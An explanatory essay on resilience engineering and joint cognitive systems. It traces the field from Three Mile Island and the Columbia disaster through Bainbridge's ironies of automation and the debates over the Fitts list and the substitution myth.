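# Resilience engineering and joint cognitive systems in the deployment of automation

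## What are joint cognitive systems and resilience engineering?

Resilience engineering and the study of joint cognitive systems are two linked traditions in safety research. Both grew out of studying workplaces where people supervise powerful machines, such as nuclear control rooms, cockpits, operating theatres and mission control. A joint cognitive system is the people, machines, displays and procedures that together carry out a task requiring thought, studied as one unit. The American safety researcher David Woods, who helped found both traditions, uses "resilience" to mean a system's capacity to adapt when events go beyond what its builders and managers prepared it for. The two traditions share most of their assumptions and draw on many of the same accidents.

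An airliner on a long night crossing is a typical case. Before departure, the two pilots load the route into the flight computer and check each waypoint against the paper or tablet plan. They engage the autopilot soon after take-off, and their hands are mostly off the controls from then on. During the climb, they dial in each altitude that air traffic control assigns and check that the aircraft levels off there. During the hours of cruise that follow, they compare the remaining fuel with the plan at each waypoint. They also check the weather radar, ask for a detour around a thunderstorm, work out which airports they could reach if an engine failed, and keep glancing at the text that shows the autopilot's mode. Near the destination, they load the arrival, reload it if the controller changes the runway, and decide when to resume flying by hand. Most of these hours are uneventful, but the crew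 is also there to respond if something goes wrong.

In this kind of work, which engineers call supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automatic system, watches it and steps in when needed. For example, a pilot dials in 35,000 feet, watches the climb and disconnects the autopilot if the aircraft fails to level off. Stepping in is the difficult part. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote that the "classic" approach to automating industrial plant leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. She argued that automation may expand the problems with human operators that designers hoped it would remove.

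Every such job depends on a decision about function allocation, or which tasks go to people and which to machines. A designer who gives altitude-holding to the autopilot and storm avoidance to the crew has allocated two functions. This is often sensible, but it encourages the designer to think of the crew as one more part with a specification. In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) object to this view of people as components of a work system, which they trace back at least to Newton, and more specifically to Julien Offray de La Mettrie's 1747 treatise *Man a Machine*.

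### Three Mile Island and cognitive systems engineering

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. A relief valve opened to let off pressure, as designed, but then stuck open. A lamp on the control panel went out when the control system sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Reactor coolant kept escaping for more than two hours.

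Emergency pumps had meanwhile started automatically and were forcing water into the reactor. The operators were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling circuit. The level was high because steam was forming elsewhere in the circuit and pushing water into the tank. The operators' training had warned them strongly against letting the pressuriser fill up, so they cut back the emergency flow, and about half of the core melted.

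The control room at Three Mile Island made it hard to work any of this out. A shift supervisor later testified that it had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. Maintenance tags hung on the panel, and one covered an indicator light. These conditions illustrate a distinction that both traditions make between work as imagined, the job as designers and managers picture it, and work as done, the job as people carry it out. An alarm panel makes sense when a lit alarm tells operators something new, but on every shift this crew worked in front of dozens of lit alarms that told them nothing new.

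Researchers were troubled that their theories did so little to explain the operators' behavior. Engineers could explain the valve, and they could have explained an operator who reached for the wrong switch or skipped a step in a procedure. But these operators had acted quite consistently on a wrong picture of the plant, and had held on to it for two hours despite contrary evidence on the instruments around them. A National Academies panel reviewing research needs in nuclear safety called the accident a "fundamental surprise", a term it took from Zvi Lanir. A fundamental surprise is the sudden recognition that one's beliefs do not fit reality, whereas a situational surprise, such as a stuck valve, is an unexpected event in a world one otherwise understands. The discovery that a trained crew could misread a plant so thoroughly was a fundamental surprise, at least for an industry that had put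 most of its faith in equipment.

According to Woods and Hollnagel in *Anomaly response*, the surprise set off an international effort to find out how teams of operators actually deal with plant emergencies. Woods had finished a doctorate on perception and attention that same year and joined Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, to work on control-room displays. Woods and Hollnagel describe an episode from the following year, when a team watched operators handle simulated faults in a full-scale training simulator. Over several runs, the observers noticed that one operator would walk over to check the reactor displays, and they could not tell how he knew that he should. When they asked, the operators gave only vague, general answers. The observers knew the control room well but had also missed what prompted him, so somebody would have to study the operator and the room together to find it.

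Jens Rasmussen, a Danish control engineer at the Risø National Laboratory, had been doing this kind of research on nuclear control rooms, and his work shaped the next generation of researchers. His motive was safety, and he had in mind the accident at Three Mile Island and later the chemical disaster at Bhopal. *Engineering cognitive systems* (2017) contrasts him with the psychologist Don Norman, who had coined the phrase "cognitive engineering" and wanted, among other things, systems that were pleasant and even fun to use.

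In 1983 Woods and Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist, named the new approach in their paper *Cognitive systems engineering*, which its journal reprinted in 1999. They wrote that traditional research on people and machines dealt mainly with physical and physiological questions, such as whether a person can reach the switch, read the dial or stay awake. They proposed to work at the level of cognition instead, treating the person and the machine as a single system. At Three Mile Island, a traditional researcher would ask whether the operators could see the lamp, while one following Hollnagel and Woods would ask how a crew would picture the state of the coolant, given the lamp, the gauge, the alarms and their training together. In *Cognitive Systems Engineering at 40, Part I* (2023), a panel of early members of the field said that it arguably began with the 1983 paper.

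The field then spent a decade on the idea of human error. A small conference at Columbia Falls, Maine, in 1980 led to workshops at Bellagio in 1983 and Bad Homburg in 1986, and to *Behind Human Error*, a long report by Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994). The colleagues included Richard Cook, a physician who studied how anaesthetists cope with their equipment and with each other's schedules, and Nadine Sarter, who studied how airline pilots lose track of what their cockpit automation is doing. The report treats an erroneous action as a symptom that should prompt further investigation, whereas most investigations of the time ended once they had found one.

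Woods and colleagues also conceded that theirs was "not a mature body of work", that the people in the discussion had reached no complete consensus, and that fifteen years of discussion had made remarkably little difference to industry or regulators. The document opens with a parable in which enlightened people explain to a company that bad design and bad management caused its accident, not the operator. The managers ask how anyone knows that the proposed fixes will be worth the money, and the enlightened people hesitate. Woods and colleagues were making fun of themselves, but the managers' question is still a fair one to ask them.

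### From Columbia to resilience engineering

Until then, researchers had typically studied a crew at its controls. Resilience engineering shifted attention to the organisation that staffs the control room and sets its deadlines. The term slightly predates the accident people usually connect it with. In his preface to *Safety-II in Practice*, Hollnagel traces its first noted use to a presentation Woods made for NASA in 2000, when the agency was reconsidering how to manage risky missions after a series of failures. Investigators of the lost Mars missions had found managers accepting increasingly risky decisions under pressure to be "faster, better, cheaper".

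On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. Insulating foam had come loose during launch and knocked a hole in the left wing. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights, and they had returned safely. Woods, who gave the investigation board some advice, testified before a U.S. Senate committee that October about what he thought had happened inside NASA. In his account, managers took past success as evidence that the hazard was small. They came to judge damage to the shuttle's tiles by how long repairs would delay the next flight, rather than by whether the flight was safe. As the schedule tightened, safety margins shrank in ways that the people working to it could not see. He called this a drift toward failure and attributed it to the paradox that safety investments are "most important when least affordable".

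Woods also warned the senators against finding all this too obvious. In the standard experiment on hindsight bias, two groups judge the same performance by a person or team, with one group told that the episode ended badly and the other that it ended well or neutrally. The judges told of the bad outcome consistently find more fault, even when researchers warn them beforehand that knowing the outcome may sway them. Knowing how Columbia ended likewise makes NASA's managers look reckless, though before the flight they appeared to be trying to keep to a schedule.

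Woods proposed a safety office that would follow the principles of "the emerging field of resilience engineering". Congressional staff checking on NASA's reforms asked how one would design such an office. In *How to design a safety organization*, a chapter of the field's founding book, Woods admits that the question caught him completely off guard. He reasoned that safety offices tend to fail by raising doubts about production and then having nothing to offer when line managers ask what to do about them. A better office would have its own money and enough independence to challenge senior management, but it would also take part in everyday decisions such as granting waivers and reviewing readiness for flight. Through that involvement, it could monitor the gap between work as imagined and work as practised.

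Woods acknowledges that these requirements conflict, because the closer an office is to daily decisions, the harder it is to keep it independent of them. In support, he draws an analogy with the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's research on fisheries and irrigation, which found that people often manage a shared resource well through several overlapping centres of authority, without a single commander. The analogy is suggestive, but a safety margin is much harder to measure than a catch of fish, and that difficulty was the original problem at NASA.

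The new field's first symposium took place in Söderköping, Sweden, from 25 to 29 October 2004, according to the *Proceedings of the fourth Resilience Engineering Symposium* (2013). Fourteen senior researchers took part in the discussions, including Sidney Dekker, a human-factors researcher who tried to capture them in a chapter of the resulting book. *Resilience Engineering: Concepts and Precepts*, edited by Hollnagel, Woods and the engineer Nancy Leveson, appeared in January 2006. It collected 21 papers, mostly by academics from the United States and Europe; Sweden's aviation authority and nuclear inspectorate had sponsored the meeting, as Evans noted in the review *Resilience Engineering* (2006).

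It defined resilience cautiously, as an organisation's ability to keep or regain a stable state so that it can carry on after a major mishap or under continuous stress. In *Resilience Engineering*, an account of the field on his own website, Hollnagel later judged that definition too narrow because it covered only threats and breakdowns. He widened it to cover performance under all conditions, including opportunities, but the founders have still not agreed on one meaning.

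### The claim the two traditions share

Despite the differences, the shared claim is that safety comes partly from people adapting to what designers did not foresee. In its strongest form, the argument is that no designer can anticipate everything that will happen in a reactor, an airliner or a hospital. Automation and procedures work well in the cases the designer foresaw. In other cases, somebody has to notice that the situation does not fit the plan and do something else. This usually works, so nobody investigates it and it leaves hardly any trace, whereas the adaptations that fail appear in accident reports as human error. A manager who learns about safety only from accident reports will therefore see people as the weak part of the system, will automate their work or constrain them, and may remove a protection that nobody had recorded.

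Hollnagel also argues that things go wrong in more or less the same way as they go right, because people always try to do what seems right to them at the time. He cites the physicist Ernst Mach's view that knowledge and error come from the same mental sources, and that people can tell them apart only by whether they succeed. If so, training or engineering that removes bad adaptations may also remove good ones.

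The "partly" in the claim is important because both traditions can accept that automatic shutdown systems save lives and that people cause accidents. At Three Mile Island, human adaptation made the accident much worse and then helped to end it. The automatic pumps were working correctly, but the operators turned them down in response to what they believed was happening. Had they left the pumps alone, the core would very probably have survived. The leak stopped because somebody who had just come on shift looked at the readings afresh, suspected the relief valve and had a backup valve closed behind it, which no automatic system on the plant would have done. A single case cannot show whether human adaptation more often worsens accidents or helps to end them.

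The claim would be in doubt if two comparable operations differed mainly in how much discretion they left to people, and the one with less discretion had fewer serious accidents over a long period, including accidents that began with something new. That would mean the adaptations did more harm than good. It would also count against the claim if close observation of ordinary work showed people starting about as many emergencies as they prevented. And if most celebrated rescues followed a checklist that a designer had written for just that situation, the designers' foresight would deserve the credit.

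These claims can be tested only if researchers decide what counts as a successful adaptation before they know the outcome. Otherwise they can credit every good outcome to human resourcefulness and blame every bad one on the system, and no evidence could ever prove them wrong. The hindsight experiments that Woods described to the Senate also apply here. If knowing about a disaster makes ordinary conduct look negligent, then knowing about a lucky escape may well make ordinary conduct, or even a gamble, look skillful.

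## Why study people and machines as one system?

At Three Mile Island, the lamp, the alarm panel and the operators' training all led operators to the same mistaken view of the plant. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) defines the unit of study broadly enough to include all three, along with the workers' formal and informal organisation and even simple aids such as paper notes.

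In a joint cognitive system, several people share the thinking with one another and with machines that behave somewhat like agents. The tools also change how people think. A pilot whose flight computer predicts the fuel remaining at each waypoint checks the prediction instead of doing the sum, and checking takes a different skill. People also change the tools, often in ways the designers did not expect, as when a nurse tapes a handwritten limit beside a monitor.

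Hollnagel and Woods later defined the idea more formally, as Sanderson (2017) describes in *Understanding Cognitive Work*. A cognitive system is one capable of "anti-entropic behavior", which roughly means that it can keep things in order despite disturbances. People and intelligent devices both qualify. A joint cognitive system combines a cognitive system with at least one other, or with an object or rule that it uses in its work, so an accountant with a pencil and a rounding rule is a joint cognitive system. The definition is so broad that researchers still have to decide, case by case, where the system ends.

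Ambulance dispatch, an example in *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023), illustrates where to draw a system's boundary. Suppose a caller waited forty minutes for an ambulance and the service wants to know why. The system includes the dispatchers, their map, their radio, the software that suggests a vehicle and the rules on which calls come first. It also includes the drivers, who are miles away and see a road instead of a map, because the dispatchers cannot get anyone to the caller without them. Traffic is outside the system because nobody in the system controls it, even though it affects the outcome.

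It is harder to decide whether the hospital belongs in the system. If ambulances were queuing there to hand over patients, the dispatchers could only wait, so a study to improve the control room would treat the queue as part of the environment. A study for a regional health authority would include the hospital, because the authority can change how it admits patients. The boundary depends on the question and on who can act on the answer. An investigator ought to state both, since a badly placed boundary can leave the cause of the delay outside the study.

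### How a system keeps or loses control

Hollnagel's contextual control model, which he published in 1993, describes how such a system behaves under pressure. He held that the essence of control is planning, and he distinguished four modes by how far ahead people plan:

- **Strategic:** a dispatcher thinks about the whole evening and moves a spare ambulance towards the stadium before the match ends.
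- **Tactical:** the dispatcher follows known procedures a few steps ahead, sending the nearest free vehicle and arranging cover for its district.
- **Opportunistic:** time or knowledge is short, and the dispatcher acts on whatever stands out, such as the newest call or the loudest alarm.
- **Scrambled:** the choice of the next action is close to random, and the dispatcher may be panicking. Hollnagel expected most errors here.

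People move between modes mainly according to how much time they think they have. That depends on the time they actually have, the pace of events, their competence, the support of their organisation and the design of the equipment. In the model, competence includes both the actions a person can carry out in the situation and the plans, rules and habits that guide the choice among them. A wrong action in scrambled mode uses up time and moves the goal further away, which makes the next action more frantic. If the action is right, the goal gets nearer, and the person feels less rushed and can begin to plan again.

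In *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model*, Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues describe their study as the first independent test of the model. They asked 24 teams of four, mostly students, to balance supply and demand in a simulated gas network for about an hour. Each member ran one region. Demand could change at any time, and altering the total inflow of gas carried heavy penalties, so the teams did best when they coordinated. Half the teams shared a room, and half worked in separate rooms with telephones and video. Within each group, half the teams saw a three-dimensional picture of the plant and half saw an abstract display, a hexagon that became irregular as the network moved away from its best state. A researcher watched the recordings and assigned each minute to one of the model's modes.

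Hollnagel had predicted that people usually move along the scale one step at a time, and 275 of the 280 changes of mode were single steps. Teams that shared a room spent more time in tactical control, while teams in separate rooms with the three-dimensional picture spent more time in scrambled control.

The 275 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the modes are grades on a single scale and a coder who watches a team gradually get into difficulty will tend to pass through the middle grades. Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that their coding scheme may explain why they never saw a jump between strategic and scrambled. A second coder checked only three of the 24 recordings, although the two coders agreed well on those. The differences between the rooms are better evidence for the joint view, because the teams had similar experience and the same task, but their control of it varied with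 where they sat and what they looked at.

### The expert system and its human assistant

Norros and Salo (2009), in *Design of joint systems*, point out that treating people and technology as a functional unity was not a new idea, and ask why it had become so appealing. For Woods, one reason was a new kind of software, the expert system, which used specialists' knowledge to solve problems such as choosing an antibiotic. Programmers were building these systems by the mid-1980s, and anyone using one was dealing with a second, artificial decision maker.

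In *Cognitive Technologies*, a magazine article for AI researchers, Woods analyzes an imaginary but typical example. The user starts a session, gathers the data the program requests, and accepts or overrides the solution it offers. The designers have concentrated on making the program usually right and have left the user to gather its data and catch its mistakes, so the person serves as an interface between the machine and the world. Woods quotes one proposal to let doctors report facts they considered important "even if they are not used internally", in order to make them more willing to accept the program's answer.

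Woods thought this arrangement put users in a double bind. They are responsible for the outcome and formally have the authority to override the machine, but they can only accept or reject its answers. Some will find reasons to reject every answer, while others will never override the machine because the penalty for doing so wrongly is too high. By contrast, a doctor who refers a patient to a human specialist generally hands over responsibility and authority together. Users also need some expertise to recognise a bad answer, and they have little chance to develop it when their job is to fetch data.

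He proposed judging the person and the machine by their joint performance, which should be better than either could achieve alone. Part of the case for this standard comes from an earlier mathematical model by Woods and Robert Sorkin, which treats an automatic fault detector and the person who checks its alarms as two decision makers in series. The detector has a sensitivity (how well it distinguishes faults from normal operation) and a threshold (how much evidence it needs before it sounds an alarm).

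Suppose 100 of every 10,000 checks involve a real fault. A detector with a low threshold might catch 99 of those faults and raise 2,475 false alarms, so only one alarm in 26 would be real. An equally sensitive detector with a high threshold would, on the usual bell-curve assumptions, catch 75 faults and raise 99 false alarms, so more than four alarms in ten would be real. A busy operator will soon learn to treat the two detectors' alarms very differently, but an engineer who measured only sensitivity would find no difference between them. According to Woods, how well the person and machine perform together depends on how the threshold interacts with the person's workload and way of monitoring, and they can perform worse together than the machine would alone.

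He also drew on research by Alty and Coombs into how computer advisers at a university helped users. In the unsatisfactory meetings, the adviser behaved much like the imaginary program, asking for specific facts, thinking for a while and announcing a solution with little explanation. This usually solved a problem, though often not the one the user had. In the better meetings, adviser and user shared control and worked out together what the problem was.

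Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, then studied a real program of this type by watching technicians use an expert system to find faults in electromechanical equipment. The program selected each check, and the technician carried it out and typed in the result. Its designers had expected each session to continue this way until the program identified the fault.

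Departures from that path were common. Some instructions were too vague to follow without knowing their purpose. Some machines were in a condition the program was not designed for, and some had faults it could not diagnose. Technicians also made mistakes when carrying out a check or entering its result, and then had to work out how to get the program back on course. Those who succeeded tended to form their own idea of what was wrong, notice when a line of questioning had stopped making sense, and steer the program away from it. Technicians who simply did as they were told were more likely to follow the program into a dead end.

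This comparison has a weakness, since the active technicians may have known more about the equipment. Even if they did, the design was still flawed, because its designers had meant the user's role to require little knowledge. Roth and colleagues found that the program depended on expertise its designers had not planned for.

### Watching work and staging it

Testing the program on typed-in cases could not have revealed this. Woods similarly complained that laboratory psychology still studied problem solving without even a pencil and paper. Cognitive systems engineers usually begin in the workplace instead, by collecting critical incidents, watching people work and asking them to explain what they are doing.

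The next step is to generalise from one workplace to others. Sanderson describes how Yan Xiao did this with anaesthetists. Xiao noticed that they filled syringes in advance and laid them out systematically. He concluded that these habits served as reminders and moved work out of the busiest moments. At the most general level, he proposed that experienced practitioners make responding simpler by anticipating what may happen and rearranging their workspace. Because this claim isn't specific to anaesthesia, other researchers can look for counterexamples in a cockpit or a control room.

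During fieldwork, the event a researcher wants to study may not happen. Researchers in this tradition therefore use staged scenarios, which Woods has called "scaled worlds" and later "staged worlds". The researcher picks a difficulty found in field studies, builds a realistic situation around it, and runs several experienced practitioners through that situation with their usual tools. For example, a researcher who wanted to know how dispatchers notice stale information could stage a busy evening in which one ambulance's position stops updating without an alert. This might not happen even once during a month in a real control room. The researcher would record what each dispatcher looked at, said and did, and trace when and why each became suspicious. Sarter and Woods used this approach with airline pilots and their flight computers.

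Staged scenarios preserve much of what makes real work hard, and they let a researcher compare how people handle the same problem. They cannot show how common the problem is, because the researcher introduced it. If most dispatchers in a scenario miss an ambulance whose position has frozen on the display, the service learns that the display has a weakness, but it still needs to check its own records to find out how often positions freeze.

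The third part of the method is to treat a new design as a prediction. Sanderson quotes Woods as saying that "designs are hypotheses about how artifacts shape cognition and collaboration". Kim Vicente, for example, theorized that operators handle unanticipated events better when they can reason from knowledge of the plant, and that a display can help by showing how the plant's parts serve its purposes. He built two displays for the same heating process, only one of which followed this principle, so that he could test the theory by comparing how operators performed with each.

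A hospital that installs a program to prioritise patients is running a similar experiment, usually without stating what it expects. It could write down beforehand which decisions nurses will make differently, what new checking they will have to do, and when. Sarter and Woods warn that the extra demands of clumsy technology tend to come at the busiest or most critical times. An average over the whole day could easily hide these demands.

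### Where the parts join

A designer who accepts that person and machine form one system still has to decide where they meet. Lundberg and Johansson (2020), in *A framework for describing interaction*, look for three kinds of point in an episode: where the operator can receive information about the process, where the operator can decide, and where the operator can act on it. They place each point in time and on one of six levels. In an ambulance control room, the levels might look like this:

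| Level | What it concerns | Example in ambulance dispatch |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | What kind of situation this is | One road accident, or a disaster with many casualties |
| 5. Effects | The overall goals | Reach the sickest patients in time |
| 4. Values | Trade-offs between goals | A faster response here against thinner cover elsewhere |
| 3. Generic | Plans that fit many cases | Send two vehicles to any cardiac arrest |
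| 2. Implementations | Assigning particular resources | This crew, by this route |
| 1. Physical | Objects and their properties | Where the vehicle is now |

The table makes it easy to spot designs that support dispatchers only at the bottom level. If a screen shows only vehicle positions, for example, dispatchers must work out unaided whether a disaster is happening, which is a top-level judgement. Controls can have the same fault. If the software balances speed against cover using a formula that dispatchers cannot adjust, they can change its priorities only by overruling its choices one vehicle at a time.

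Lundberg and Johansson apply their notation to an episode in a control-tower simulator and to a planned system for managing drone traffic. These examples show that an analyst can describe an episode with the notation, but not that two analysts would describe it alike or that the resulting designs would be better.

They also object that older models assume a single automatic system working at a single level. Real control rooms accumulate separate tools, some of which exchange no data. For instance, a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft adds a window to air traffic controllers' screens without replacing any of the earlier information, and controllers in a hurry have to choose which to consult.

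The objection also applies to AI. According to *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings*, the great majority of studies of people teaming with machines up to 2023 paired one person with one machine. The paper predicts that the abilities of people and AI systems will increasingly overlap, so a task may move between them as circumstances change. It recommends designing groups that can reorganise themselves without waiting for a central plan. Its main evidence comes from human crews. On the American warship Palau, the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins found that ten people took part in fixing the ship's position and that none of them alone determined its progress. On aircraft carriers, researchers have watched a rigid hierarchy give way to informal arrangements when the work required it.

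The paper also cites a 2018 study of military transport planning, led by Emilie Roth, the first author of the technician study. The software's proposed schedules were usually out of date because conditions and the commander's priorities kept changing. When planners could adjust the software's assumptions and add their own options, they considered a wider range of schedules than they might have thought of alone.

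This is good support for letting people redirect one machine, but weaker support for self-organising teams with several AI systems, which the paper illustrates only with a hypothetical case. Sailors who step into each other's jobs have usually spent months watching those jobs. Field studies of sailors cannot show whether several AI systems would keep track of one another's work, or whether a person could tell which system was now doing what.

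### What the wider unit explains, and whom it holds responsible

Separate tests of people and machines do not predict how they will perform together unless somebody also studies how they are coupled. The technicians' dead ends support this claim, and so do the gas teams' different results in different rooms. Ordinary tests of whether a detector works are still useful. Woods makes a stronger claim, that people, tools and the demands of the world are so closely linked that nobody can understand cognitive work by studying each alone and then combining the results. His own alarm analysis suggests that this goes too far. It measures the detector and describes the person separately, then works out how the two will perform together. It succeeds because it also includes what an alarm is worth to the person who hears it.

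A more practical worry is that nobody in particular will answer for the result if the whole system does the thinking. The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations adopted the joint view in its guidance on new technology, *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024). The federation holds that only people can be responsible, because people design machines and decide how much authority to delegate to them. Operators, supervisors, designers, managers and politicians therefore share responsibility for how the system performs, and singling out one of them as mainly responsible "doesn't make sense".

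Controllers stand to benefit from this conclusion because they are the closest people at hand to blame after an accident. It is also hasty, because even when many people contribute to an accident, one of them may have contributed far more than the others, for example by switching off a warning to save money. IFATCA itself writes of "apportioning responsibility between humans", which means deciding who bears the larger share.

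The joint view can help with that task if the analyst asks what each person knew and could have changed. Woods does this in describing a double bind, where he separates the user who must answer for a decision from the designer who left that user no good way to make it. Lundberg and Johansson give a clearer example, in which a ground-proximity warning orders a pilot to "pull up". The pilot has no real alternative but to obey, so for those few seconds the machine is controlling the pilot. If the warning is false and the sudden climb injures passengers, an analyst who studies only the pilot will find a person who pulled too hard on the controls. An analyst who studies the joint system will also find the engineers who set the warning's threshold and the airline that trained its crews to obey at once, and will then have to decide which of these people had reason to expect a false alarm.

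## Why does automating a task change the work that remains?

Automating the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. Bainbridge made this point in a 1983 paper, mainly about process plants. She described a series of ironies, meaning outcomes directly opposite to what one would expect.

Bainbridge begins with a designer who considers operators unreliable and inefficient and wants to get rid of them. Designers make mistakes too, and Bainbridge thought their mistakes could be a major source of trouble in running a plant, though she admitted that people who had collected figures on this were reluctant to publish them. The designer also can't get rid of the operator entirely, because some tasks are left to people when nobody can think how to automate them. These tasks may have little to do with one another, and the designer may have given little thought to helping anyone do them.

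Most of the work that remains is watching the automatic system and stepping in when it fails. By then the process is already behaving abnormally, so the operator needs more skill than usual and fewer distractions. But skills fade without practice, and someone who has only been watching lacks a detailed picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to a sudden alarm has no time to do this.

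Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance to argue that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. The designer therefore adds an automatic alarm, but somebody then has to notice if the alarm stops working. Some managers require operators to log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

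Checking a computer's decisions is also difficult for a person because the plant's owners installed the computer to weigh more factors, faster and more precisely, than a person could. The operator can't repeat that reasoning as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this task impossible, asking on what basis human judgement, if it was too poor to make these decisions, could accept or reject them.

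The job is also boring and carries heavy responsibility, a combination she ranked among the worst. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual. Her last irony was that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training. They rarely need anyone to step in, so their operators don't get the practice that comes from dealing with frequent alarms.

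Calling the human monitor's task "impossible" is too strong. People in vigilance experiments miss more signals as a watch goes on, which is worrying in a control room, but they don't miss all of them. Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it. A driver who couldn't calculate the fastest route across a city can still see that a suggested route crosses a closed bridge. Bainbridge's argument is strongest where a bad decision has no such visible sign.

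The experiments she reviewed also had mixed results. In one, operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. In another, people controlled a single process better by hand, but they did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where they had many other tasks. Her paper is therefore a poor argument against automation in general, and she did not present it as one.

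### The Fitts list

Bainbridge agreed with colleagues that one popular method of function allocation was no longer sufficient. It came from a 1951 report on air traffic control edited by the American psychologist Paul Fitts, which listed what people and machines each seemed to do better. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (2011), de Winter and Dodou reproduce its eleven entries, which run roughly as follows:

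| People were better at | Machines of 1951 were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns in light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
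| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

A designer who follows the list literally automates whatever machines do better and leaves the rest to people. The list is easy to use, and a 1997 review found that practitioners still relied on it, or a variant of it, more than on any other technique.

*MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (Dekker and Woods, 2002) takes its title from lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". It argued that no refinement would fix these lists, because the real effects of automation are qualitative. Automation transforms the way people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so a designer can't divide up the old tasks and expect them to stay as they were. Dekker and Woods thought the more pressing question was how to make people and automation "get along together".

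Suppose a doctor takes ten minutes to write a discharge letter, and a program can draft one in seconds. Going by the list, the program would get the job, saving ten minutes. But the doctor has to sign the letter, and checking it against the patient's notes takes seven minutes, so the saving is only three. The doctor may also have used those ten minutes to think through the case, and may sometimes have noticed a forgotten prescription. Because nobody would have listed this as a task, it would not have been assigned to either the doctor or the program.

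De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list as an adequate approximation. They judge it as a scientific theory, using six criteria that include plausibility, simplicity and fit with observation. They concede that it leaves out motivation, fatigue, learning, cost and the organisation around the work, but so does any simple model. The more detailed models proposed since tend to apply only to narrow cases. In their view, the list captures the main regularity, that engineers automate what machines do better, starting with routine work. They add that advice to make people and machines complement each other does not tell a designer whether to automate a particular function.

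Defenders of Fitts's list also rightly point out that the 1951 report containing it warned against assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when they broke down. The report predicted that pilots who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some of their manual skill, and it recommended giving people active roles to keep them alert. Many of Bainbridge's ironies were therefore in print three decades before her paper, in the same document as the list that her successors attack. Fitts himself was less attached to the list than its defenders are. In 1962 he wrote that he had fallen into the trap of making such a list, and he called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

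This disagreement is partly about what the list is for. De Winter and Dodou say it is meant to explain decisions that engineers have already made, not to guide new ones, while Dekker and Woods object to using it to design systems. They could both be right, since a list might predict quite well which tasks companies will automate without predicting how the remaining work will turn out. But de Winter and Dodou also write that if the machine surpasses the human, "the function must be automated", and they praise the list for giving explicit answers about what to automate. An engineer would reasonably take these statements as guidance.

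The two sides disagree about the size of the effects that the list omits. If checking and coordination take little effort, comparing people and machines task by task will give nearly the right answer, as it probably does for a pump that replaces a person with a bucket. With the discharge letters, the omitted effects cancel most of the gain. Dekker and Woods treat these effects as the main result of automation, while de Winter and Dodou treat them as refinements. Neither view can be right for every task, so to find out which applies, a designer will have to try the new arrangement with the people who will work in it.

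### The substitution myth

Such lists assume that a machine can take over a person's task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, calls this belief the substitution myth. Hollnagel and Dekker call it the substitution principle and explain that it holds only when the parts don't interact and don't wear appreciably. One light bulb can replace another because the rest of the lamp works the same way with either. A surgical team doesn't meet the first condition, because each member interacts with everyone else in the room.

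Woods describes what typically happens when new technology arrives in a workplace. First it brings new capabilities, which also raise demands, quicken the pace and tie parts of the work more closely together. It also brings new complexities, especially when its designers have used the technology clumsily. The people doing the work still have to get the job done, so they adapt by using the parts that help and working around the rest. The designers did not foresee these complexities or adaptations.

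Hollnagel and Dekker retell a case from heart surgery that fits most of this sequence. Richard Cook and Woods had studied how anaesthetic teams adapted to new equipment for monitoring patients on heart-lung machines. The teams needed to follow rapid changes in blood pressure, but the equipment made this difficult, so they developed an elaborate routine to set it up before each operation. Technicians plugged in the cables, labelled each channel, zeroed the sensors, chose which channels would appear in a window with a fixed scale, and called up that window. The staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although they had to recreate it every time.

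That name illustrates the last step in Woods's sequence, where successful adaptation hides the complexity from the people who could remove it. A designer who visited during surgery would have seen a team reading a clear display and heard them call it normal. If a technician had mislabeled a channel, an investigator could have found a simple human error and recommended more care with labels.

Woods drew this pattern from studies of workplaces undergoing technological change, and researchers have more to write about when a change causes trouble than when it goes smoothly. The pattern is therefore more useful as a list of things to look for than as a forecast for any particular device.

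It is also unclear who believes the substitution myth. De Winter and Dodou argue that the 1951 report never treated machines as simple substitutes, because it gave people's special abilities a central place. Woods maintains that the belief is usually expressed indirectly, which makes it hard to document. A project's budget is a good place to look for it. A hospital that counts the ten minutes saved on each discharge letter but allows no time for checking has assumed substitution, even if its managers would all reject the idea if asked.

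### Ironies in human factors itself

Hollnagel and Dekker extend Bainbridge's criticism to human factors, the field in which they and most others in this dispute have worked. They name four standard remedies for unreliable human performance: training, procedures, design and automation. They argue that all four are meant to make people's behaviour less variable but depend on that variability, because people have to fill the gap between work as imagined and work as done.

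Training has been compared to the work of Procrustes, the innkeeper of Greek legend who made his guests fit the bed by stretching them or cutting off their legs. Some training shortens workers by teaching them only what the task requires, which leaves them little to fall back on when the task's specification is wrong. Other training stretches them to operate machines that nobody could run by intuition.

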